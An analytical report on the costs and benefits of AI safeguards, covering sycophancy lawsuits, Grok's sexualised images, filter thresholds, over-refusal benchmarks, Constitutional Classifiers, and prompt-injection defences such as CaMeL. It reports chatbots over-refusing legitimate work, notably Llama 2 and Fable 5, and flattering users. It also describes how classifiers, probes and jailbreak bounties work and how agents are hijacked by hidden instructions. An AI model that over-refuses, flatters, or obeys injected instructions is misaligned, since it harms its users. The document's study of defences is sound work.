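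OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction should help it detect flattery that people enjoy at first and then tire of. It would not help with a harmful attachment that lasts, because the people who fought to keep GPT-4o said they were satisfied with it.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI versions of fictional or invented characters, has given up a large amount of use for safety reasons. According to data reported by Sherwood News, its younger users visited 26 times a month for about 18 minutes each time, while ChatGPT's users visited 13 times for about 6 minutes. Character.AI's younger users therefore spent nearly 8 hours a month on it, six times as long as people spent on ChatGPT.

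On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Fortune (2025) reported that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Megan Garcia had brought one of them after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A judge had refused to dismiss the company's two founders from her case, and her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project hoped the ruling would slow the industry down.

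Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, said the ban "wasn't a very hard decision", though he expected some users to leave. A rough calculation suggests why it may have been easy. Sacra, an investment research company, estimated Character.AI's revenue at $30 million a year in July 2025, and the platform reported 20 million monthly users, which works out at $1.50 per user a year. If a million teenagers who each brought in the average amount left, the company would lose $1.5 million a year, and a single serious lawsuit could easily cost more. People who chat for hours without paying also use compute that the company has to pay for. The loss looks bigger to an investor who values the company for its growth and its hold on young people.

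Some teenagers may also get around the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how the company would verify ages. If teenagers pass as adults, the company loses less use, but the ban also does less for safety. The ban did not end the company's legal trouble either. The company settled several suits over harm to teenagers in January 2026, and Kentucky's attorney general sued it a day later, according to the blog RoboRhythms.

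### Do lost trust and legal costs reverse the balance?

Defenders of the market can reply that these gains are temporary because users stop trusting a product that manipulates them and courts make the company pay for the damage. The April update offers some support for the first claim. The A/B testers had liked HH, but once it was public, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, and the company withdrew it within days. People enjoy a flattering answer in private but find it embarrassing when thousands of others post theirs online. The backlash did not extend to GG, which was subtler and stayed in use for months. Public ridicule seems to work against sycophancy that people notice, but the sycophancy they don't notice is probably more dangerous.

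The lawsuits are still undecided. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. A California court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and by 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. In December, the families were still fighting over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

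State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled with states in August.

Nobody knows yet whether the lawsuits will cost OpenAI enough to outweigh the gain from a more agreeable chatbot. If each of the 33 coordinated cases cost $10 million, the total of $330 million would be less than 0.1 percent of the company's $500 billion valuation in late 2025. If a more agreeable chatbot raised that valuation by 1 percent, the gain would be $5 billion, and each case would have to cost about $150 million to cancel it. The state suits could cost far more than the families' cases because they concern the public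 as a whole. A few lawsuits were apparently enough for Character.AI, which is a much smaller company.

The costs also arrive late. Twenty months after the April update, the California courts had not decided whether OpenAI was liable. A manager who looked 12 months ahead, as the definition of an alignment windfall requires, would have counted legal fees and bad publicity but no damages. OpenAI made ChatGPT safer within that time, so the threat of lawsuits, the bad press and its own employees' concern probably had some effect before any court ruled.

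## Did content filters add value or only cost?

Sycophancy comes from a model's training, so removing it usually means changing the model. A content filter, however, sits outside the model, so a developer can make it stricter or looser in minutes. Companies have lost money both by blocking legitimate use and by letting harm through.

### How a filter works

An input filter checks the user's request before the model answers it. A classifier scores how likely the request is to belong to a forbidden category, such as sexual images of real people. If the score is above a threshold the developer has chosen, the system refuses and the model never runs. An output filter makes the same check on the finished picture, or on text as the model writes it. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, but by then the company has already paid for the compute. Many products use both. A model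 trained to refuse does a similar job and makes similar mistakes, but it has no threshold for the developer to adjust.

Lowering a content filter's threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, a product receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
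|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 800 | 999 | 56% |
| Middle | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Strict | 990 | 29,970 | 97% |

At the middle setting, the filter lets through 99 percent of harmless requests, but 91 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so blocking 1 percent of them means about ten wrongful blocks for every harmful request.

Making the filter stricter also brings diminishing returns. Going from the loose setting to the middle one stops 150 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 60 more harmless ones for each. Going from middle to strict stops only 40 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 500 more harmless ones for each. If a wrongly blocked request costs the company 10 cents in lost business, the first step pays for itself when a harmful answer costs more than $6 on average, and the second only when it costs more than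 $50.

The same filter looks much better where harm is common. If one request in ten were harmful, only 9 percent of the blocks at the middle setting would fall on innocent users. An office assistant and an anonymous image generator may therefore need different thresholds, even with the same classifier. (All of this assumes that users don't disguise their requests, which determined attackers do.)

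### What X lost after it cut moderation

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and cut its moderation of users' posts. X told Australia's online safety regulator that its trust and safety staff, including contractors, fell from 4,062 to 2,849 by May 2023. Moderating users' posts is different from filtering an AI system's output, but X's revenue figures are better evidence than any that exist for a chatbot.

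Twitter's advertising revenue was $1.076 billion in its last quarter as a public company, in 2022. X's was $367 million in the second quarter of 2026, 66 percent less, according to MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026). That was more than in the previous quarter but $83 million less than a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026).

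Subscriptions have not made up for X's lost advertising revenue. About 4.4 million people pay for its Premium plans, according to Social Media Today. If each paid $10 a month, they would bring in about $530 million a year, less than a fifth of the roughly $2.8 billion a year in lost advertising.

Musk's cuts to moderation did not cause all of that loss. He also publicly swore at advertisers in November 2023, and X sued some of the largest. *X le še bleda senca Twitterja* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, reports that X's revenue fell from $870 million in the first half of 2025 to $710 million in the first half of 2026, and that the company blamed a move to a new advertising platform. Monitor found this hard to believe, because the finance chief had used the same move to explain why revenue had risen since the previous quarter.

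Still, the cuts could have lost X money even if they caused only a small part of the decline in advertising. If each of the 1,213 departed staff had cost $100,000 a year, X saved about $120 million. If 60 cents of every advertising dollar is profit, the lost advertising cost X about $1.7 billion. On these assumptions, the cuts lost money if they caused more than about 7 percent of the decline. They probably did, since advertisers care a great deal about what appears next to their ads.

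### Grok's sexualised images

SpaceX now owns both X and xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok edit photos of real people to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, a number that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had estimated from a sample.

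The company had spent very little on preventing this. Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot was growing towards an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

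Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, then restored access within weeks after X promised safeguards. X also restricted the editing of pictures of real people that month. According to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the British communications regulator Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept its new investigation open, and the country's data protection regulator started another. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform despite the restrictions.

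Neither of the main European investigations had produced a fine by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts with no age check could see pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, so the investigation led to a change even without a penalty. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom said the same day it was still concerned about X's removal of illegal hate and terrorist posts, although X had become faster at responding. The European Commission was also still investigating when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

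The possible fines are large compared with the cost of a safety team. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. If Ofcom used that figure, the maximum fine would be $320 million. A hundred safety staff at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a maximum fine by 16 percentage points, before counting lawsuits or lost markets. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company that expects a fine of $30 million would not recover the team's cost by avoiding it.

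When SpaceX filed to list its shares in 2026, it warned that it might lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, as The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports. Companies make such disclosures partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning was not a forecast. Investors who disliked the risk could do little except avoid the shares, because the share structure "concentrates voting control with Mr. Musk", according to the filing as quoted in Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*.

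The damage has not shown up in the division's revenue, but that revenue is almost no help in judging whether Grok lost customers. It nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Much of that came from leasing out computing power and from Cursor, a coding business that SpaceX acquired. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use the company's data centres. A quarter's payments at the full rate would be about half of the division's revenue for that quarter.

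It may even have gained some. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Nobody has proved this, but social networks make money from attention, and weak filtering attracted plenty of it. The public evidence on Grok shows that weak filtering exposes a company to large losses, but not yet that those losses exceeded what xAI saved and gained.

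### Image generators with stricter safeguards

DALL·E 2 is the usual example of a product that lost customers because of its filters, although Leike called the link only a correlation in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Its safeguards hindered some legitimate uses, and people who wanted those could go to Stable Diffusion or Midjourney.

Leike's caution deserves a lot of weight. From August 2022, anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free, run it on their own computer and modify it. OpenAI charged for pictures and kept a waiting list until late September. Midjourney ran inside the chat service Discord, where users could watch each other's pictures appear, and many people preferred its style. Midjourney also banned many words from prompts, so its success suggests that customers will pay for a filtered image generator if they like the pictures.

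OpenAI probably lost some users because of its filters, especially artists who worked with nudity or violence and people who wanted to edit photos of faces. No public evidence shows which users left because of the filters and which left for a free product.

A poorly targeted safeguard caused Google's trouble with Gemini's images of people, which is sometimes counted as another cost of safety. Image generators often reproduce stereotypes, such as showing nearly all doctors as white men, and Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. In February 2024 users found that it also did this when they asked for German soldiers of the 1940s, and Google suspended the generation of all images of people. Google said that its tuning had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had separately become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

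The images of soldiers went wrong because the system did not reliably recognize whether a request left open what the people should look like. Adjusting a threshold could not have fixed this. A safeguard that reliably made this distinction would have protected users from stereotypes just as well, without drawing ridicule.

The mistake kept a popular feature off the market for about six months, until Google began restoring it for paying customers in late August. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $90 billion in market value, more than 4 percent, on the Monday after the suspension, but its shares were back above their earlier price within a month. The lasting harm was probably the months without the feature and some embarrassment, much less than that Monday's fall suggests.

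### Measuring over-refusal

Early chatbot users complained about refusals more than about any other safeguard. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, became notorious for refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which only means closing a program. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it conceded that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily. Meta advertised fewer false refusals as an improvement in Llama 3. Both companies evidently thought that customers cared about refusals, though neither published an estimate of lost sales.

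Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to measure the problem. The test has 250 harmless prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. The unsafe prompts keep a model from getting a perfect score by answering everything. Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the harmless prompts when it ran with Meta's original standing instructions, and 14 percent without them. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from a few lines of text that any customer running the model could delete. Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts and that Claude 3 Opus refused 9 percent.

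Cui and colleagues' OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into ones that look harmful but aren't. They then put about 1,000 of the prompts that leading models refused most often into a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard. The models that rejected the most toxic prompts tended to reject the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Most developers of that period seem to have improved safety mainly by making their models stricter, much as a company does when it lowers a filter's threshold.

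The leading models have improved on both counts at once. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 refused less than 0.1 percent of the harmless requests in its own tests, compared with almost 0.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier. Anthropic's test requests differ from XSTest's, so these rates can't be compared with the older ones. Over-refusal is still easy to cause by accident, as the SAVeR² experiments showed.

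These percentages don't measure lost sales, because the tests deliberately collect unusual requests. Suppose one real request in 200 resembles an XSTest prompt. A model that refuses 38 percent of those would refuse about one request in 500. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would be refused about once a month, which most people would tolerate. A nurse who asks about overdoses or an engineer who studies malicious software might be refused every day, and a rival could win both by refusing less. Lost sales are therefore likely to be concentrated in a few professions, some of them well paid.

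### The cost in other languages

Tests in English can also miss losses in other languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* compared aligned and unaligned models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. It covers training rather than separate filters, but both lead to the same kind of mistakes.

The researchers took four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and made a second version of each by removing the internal direction that produces refusals. This left most of the model's abilities intact. They gave both versions 100 prompts in each language from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The safety cost in language L is the share of comparisons that the unaligned version won:

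Cost(L) = P(unaligned answer preferred, in language L)

The extra cost compared with English is Cost(L) − Cost(English). In a hypothetical case where the unaligned version won 30 percent of comparisons in English and 42 percent in Korean, the extra cost for Korean users would be 12 points. This difference is more informative than either score alone, because even two equally good models would each win some comparisons.

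Safeguards reduced usefulness more in most of the other languages than in English, and in many they also gave less protection from harmful answers. Chinese speakers got almost as much protection as English speakers but still lost more usefulness in most of the models. Qwen3 seemed to lose little usefulness in some languages only because its safeguards often failed to engage there. The gap with English was generally wider for languages with less training data.

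Refusals explained most of the differences on OR-Bench-Hard. On the other two sets, the aligned and unaligned versions refused about equally often in most cases, but the aligned version still lost more comparisons outside English, mainly because its answers were less practical and covered less. A company that counts only refusals or tests only in English would miss this loss.

The study has limits as commercial evidence. An AI model translated the prompts and another judged the answers, though the researchers checked its judgements against people's. All the prompts were borderline, and open models may differ from the leading commercial ones. Even so, a company that sells mostly outside the English-speaking world should expect its safety training to cost more than English tests suggest. The remedy is probably better training data in those languages rather than weaker safeguards.

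### Who buys filtering willingly?

Advertisers are the clearest buyers of content filtering, as X discovered, but they want something narrower than safety. An advertiser is satisfied if its ads don't appear near an offensive post, even if the post stays up. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it promised to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. This protects the advertiser but does little for a user who gets bad medical advice.

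App stores can demand more because they control access to phones. Apple removed Tumblr, a blogging site, from its store in November 2018 after child abuse images got past the site's filters. The next month Tumblr banned adult content and enforced the ban with a classifier that flagged many innocent pictures. Its monthly visits fell 29 percent, from 521 million in December to 370 million in February, according to Similarweb, but Tumblr might have lost more by staying out of the store. Apple and Google have been less strict with larger companies. Three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok in January 2026, and neither did so at the time.

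Schools in the United States often have to buy filters. A law passed in 2000 requires schools and libraries that take certain federal discounts on internet access to block obscene images and, for minors, other harmful ones. This creates demand that companies compete to meet, so filtering earns money for its sellers even if pupils dislike it.

Business customers buy filtering to protect their reputations, since a bank that puts a chatbot on its website will be blamed for whatever it writes. A children's publisher may want the strictest setting, while a police force that analyses threats needs a model that will process them. Microsoft accommodates these different needs in the AI models it sells through its cloud service. Filters are on by default, and customers can adjust how strict they are but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off entirely. An adjustable filter blocks less legitimate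 use than a single threshold for everybody would, and customers who want strict filtering can still have it.

The people in Grok's pictures were not buyers of any of these kinds. Most of them had no contract with xAI and could not take their business elsewhere, so the harm to them affected the company's finances only when somebody else acted. In the most serious cases, British law lets the regulator Ofcom ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

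## What do defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection cost, and who pays?

A user who jailbreaks a model usually wants the forbidden answer, and the answer harms someone else, as Grok's pictures harmed the people in them. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its own user. The defences overlap, but those against prompt injection mainly protect the customer who pays for the product.

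### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Ordinary content filters work best when users don't disguise their requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built for disguised requests, meant to stop a model from helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, because making such a weapon takes many steps. If one bad answer ruins the attempt, an attacker with a 60 percent chance of a good answer at each of ten steps has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting through them all.

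The developers start by writing a constitution, a list in plain English of what the system should allow and block. The one for chemical weapons allows questions about common medicines and high-school chemistry, and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list of permitted topics is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

A language model without harmlessness training then writes requests on all these topics, along with answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples and adds known jailbreaking techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised forbidden requests. The training data also includes harmless text from contractors, but no customer conversations. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

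Anthropic uses this data to train an input classifier and an output classifier, both of which are language models. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because this check runs while the answer is being written, ordinary users can still watch their answers appear immediately. The developers choose the thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongful blocks below fixed limits.

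The first version was very hard to break, but it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it far too strict to sell. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Some extracted harmful information, but none found a universal jailbreak. On a sample of their attacks, harmlessness training alone cut the success rate only from about 16 to 14 percent. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2 percent, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent.

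For the second version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's announcement. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic did not find statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. In a week-long public contest to break the classifiers in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

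Development probably cost much less than a year of that compute. Anthropic paid the invited testers $95,000. The paper has about 40 authors, and if each spent a quarter of a year on it at a salary of $500,000 a year, their time cost about $5 million.

### How the compute cost fell

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the defence stronger and cheaper. Some harmful exchanges look harmless if a classifier reads the request and the answer separately, so they trained one classifier to read both together. Testers found serious jailbreaks about half as often, but the classifier used 50 percent more compute than the two it replaced.

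The researchers then added a cheap first check. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10 percent of them to a larger one. The small one can afford to be wrong quite often because it never refuses anything itself. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the smaller one a third of a unit, the average cost is:

0.33 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43 units

The cheap check makes up 77 percent of that total, because it has to read everything.

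To make the first check almost free, the researchers reused work that the main model had already done. As a model writes, it computes large numbers of internal values, called activations, which carry information about the text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p(harm) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many. During training, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't stop a harmless answer.

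In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent to the larger classifier, so the average compute falls to about 0.055 units. The system then combines the two scores, which works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Classifier compute (oldest = 100) | Customer requests refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
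|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The compute saving is the firmest of these results. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but the oldest system in their table already refused only 0.073 percent, so the probe accounts for little of the drop. The final system's security figure rests on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time, so the final system is probably stronger. No tester found a universal jailbreak for it in more than 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some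 for the version that runs the small classifier first, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

### The overhead in money

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power under short contracts in the third quarter of 2026, partly for research. If a company spent that much each quarter entirely on answering customers, the 2025 classifiers would add 23.7 percent, or about $1.19 billion a quarter. If the newer system needs 3.5 percent as much computing power as those classifiers, it would add 0.83 percent, or about $41 million. This conversion is rough because the two percentages come from somewhat different systems.

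Anthropic could hardly have ignored the larger sum. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter. It also reports that compute costs Anthropic much more under short contracts than under its multi-year deals. A company that is short of chips has to run its classifiers on the most expensive capacity it buys or serve fewer customers.

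A saving this large can determine whether a classifier is worth using. Larkfield, the invented company with the $40 million compute bill, gained $1.5 million a year from a classifier that added 5 percent to that bill. If the classifier added 23.7 percent, Larkfield would lose about $6 million a year. At 0.83 percent, it would gain about $3.2 million a year, and would still gain slightly without the banks that insisted on screening.

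### Customers who get blocked in legitimate work

As with over-refusal in general, the refusals fall mostly on a few professions. If chemists, biologists and security researchers made 1 percent of requests and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean that 5 percent of their requests were refused, though some of those refusals would be correct. Both papers contain signs of this. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

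Security researchers complained when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. The newsletter *AI Waves 13* reports that Valentina Palmiotti, of IBM's security research group X-Force, found that it refused any task even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said it treated a request for secure code as security work and downgraded him. The classifiers also read files, search results and the product's memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed could trigger a block. Anthropic conceded that the settings were too strict and promised fewer mistakes.

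These mistakes can also reduce safety, because people who find and repair software flaws ask many of the same questions as people who exploit them.

Fable had another set of safeguards that weakened some answers without telling the user. The research platform alphaXiv objected that a scientist with a failed result could not tell whether to blame the idea, the implementation or the provider. Anthropic apologised. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explained that users can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time. Invisible ones could be narrower, it said, which allowed a quick release with very few wrongful blocks. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". The choice had avoided a delay for the company and refusals for most users, but it left researchers unsure whether they could trust their results.

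Developers can reduce these costs by letting customers past a filter after checking who they are. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company offers Fable to everyone and limits Mythos to approved partners. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fewer restrictions on defensive work if they verify their identity. Vetted access recovers some of the lost sales, but the developer has to check applicants and watch for stolen accounts, and the applicants have to wait. A large bank has staff to handle the application, but an independent researcher may give up and use an open model with no safeguards.

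A developer that enforces its rules more strictly can also lose customers who really are breaking them. In the first nine months of 2026, customers that Anthropic had found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of a total of $33.2 billion. It is an upper limit on what safety enforcement could cost among these customers, because some of them may have broken only commercial terms. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement might slow its growth but did not predict by how much.

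### Why Anthropic keeps Fable conversations

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over hundreds of requests or several accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on Fable, Mythos and any later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* cites espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Stolen passwords are another concern, because a thief's requests may look normal until someone compares them with the real customer's.

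Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation if the system flags it for possible serious harm or the customer asks in writing. They cannot copy or export the conversation, and a permanent log records each time they view it.

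The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode agreements these customers had already negotiated. They could keep their old terms only by staying with older models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

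The day after the release, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Microsoft was worried about customer data and confidential information, which a flag could expose to a rival's staff. It still offered Fable to its customers in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, but only if their administrators switched it on. Microsoft warns them on its support page that the model's provider, not Microsoft, controls how the data is stored.

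Banks, hospitals, law firms and other regulated businesses had more practical objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business which lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers, change contracts and arrange audits. Some rules also restrict who may read privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Anthropic says most of these customers understood the security reasons for the rule but found it hard to comply with.

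Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much business the rule cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company discusses the problem in the share prospectus it filed in October 2026. Mowshowitz includes it among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, in which revenue grew by 47 percent after growing by 144 percent in the second. But he also mentions several unpopular Claude models, an impressive rival from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip, and outsiders can't separate these effects. A loss of even one percent of that quarter's revenue would have been $170 million, about four times the $41 million that the newer classifiers would add to a $5 billion compute bill.

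Anthropic changed the policy within three months. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to customer pressure and notes that OpenAI had adopted zero data retention. Under the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still scans for patterns of misuse, but its warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now store their prompts and answers themselves. The 30-day rule is still the default for everyone else.

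Anthropic paid to develop the system and doesn't charge for it. Customers who store the records pay their cloud provider for storage and provide the staff to review the warnings.

While the system was being introduced, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention, so their traffic did not get the long-term checks that had justified the rule. The classifiers still checked each exchange, and Anthropic could withdraw this exception from anyone who misused it. The permanent arrangement should work well against a thief with a stolen password or a dishonest employee, since the customer wants to catch both. It would work less well if the customer's own management were responsible, but someone at a large bank is unlikely to be making a biological weapon.

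### Prompt injection and browser agents

Agents need access to be useful, and that access makes prompt injection dangerous. An agent that can read email, log in to websites and make purchases can do these things for an attacker.

In August 2025, Anthropic published results from 123 test attacks, covering 29 scenarios, on an agent that works inside the Chrome browser. New defences cut the attack success rate from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. On a smaller set of four attack types specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7 percent to zero. In November, the company reported a rate of about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, even when an automated attacker could try many times. The November test was different, so the fall from 11.2 to 1 percent doesn't measure the improvement exactly.

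An attack success rate of 1 percent is still a problem for someone who uses an agent every day, and Anthropic said it was still a meaningful risk. If the agent meets one hostile page a month and each attack has an independent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 96 percent at a success rate of 23.6 percent, 76 percent at 11.2 percent, and 11 percent at 1 percent.

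Tests can also overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like ordinary fraud, would probably never be fully solved.

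These defences make the agent less convenient to use. In its first trial, Anthropic blocked the agent from financial websites and had it ask permission before making a purchase, publishing anything or sharing personal data. Each request interrupts a user who wanted the agent to do the task for them, and people who see too many requests may start approving everything without reading.

### What CaMeL gives up for its guarantees

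A developer can build a system that limits what hostile instructions can do, instead of training the model to recognise them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, CaMeL, from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and supplies the amount and account number. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never receives the email.

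A hostile email could still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and checks every action against security rules before carrying it out. One rule might allow payments only to accounts the user has saved. If an action breaks the rules, the system stops or asks the user.

On AgentDojo, a test of agents doing office work, banking and travel booking, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with these guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84 percent. It failed some tasks because it has to write its program before reading the documents, which is difficult when the instruction is something like "do whatever this email asks". CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, an alignment tax of roughly 175 percent on Leike's measure, not counting the tasks it failed to complete.

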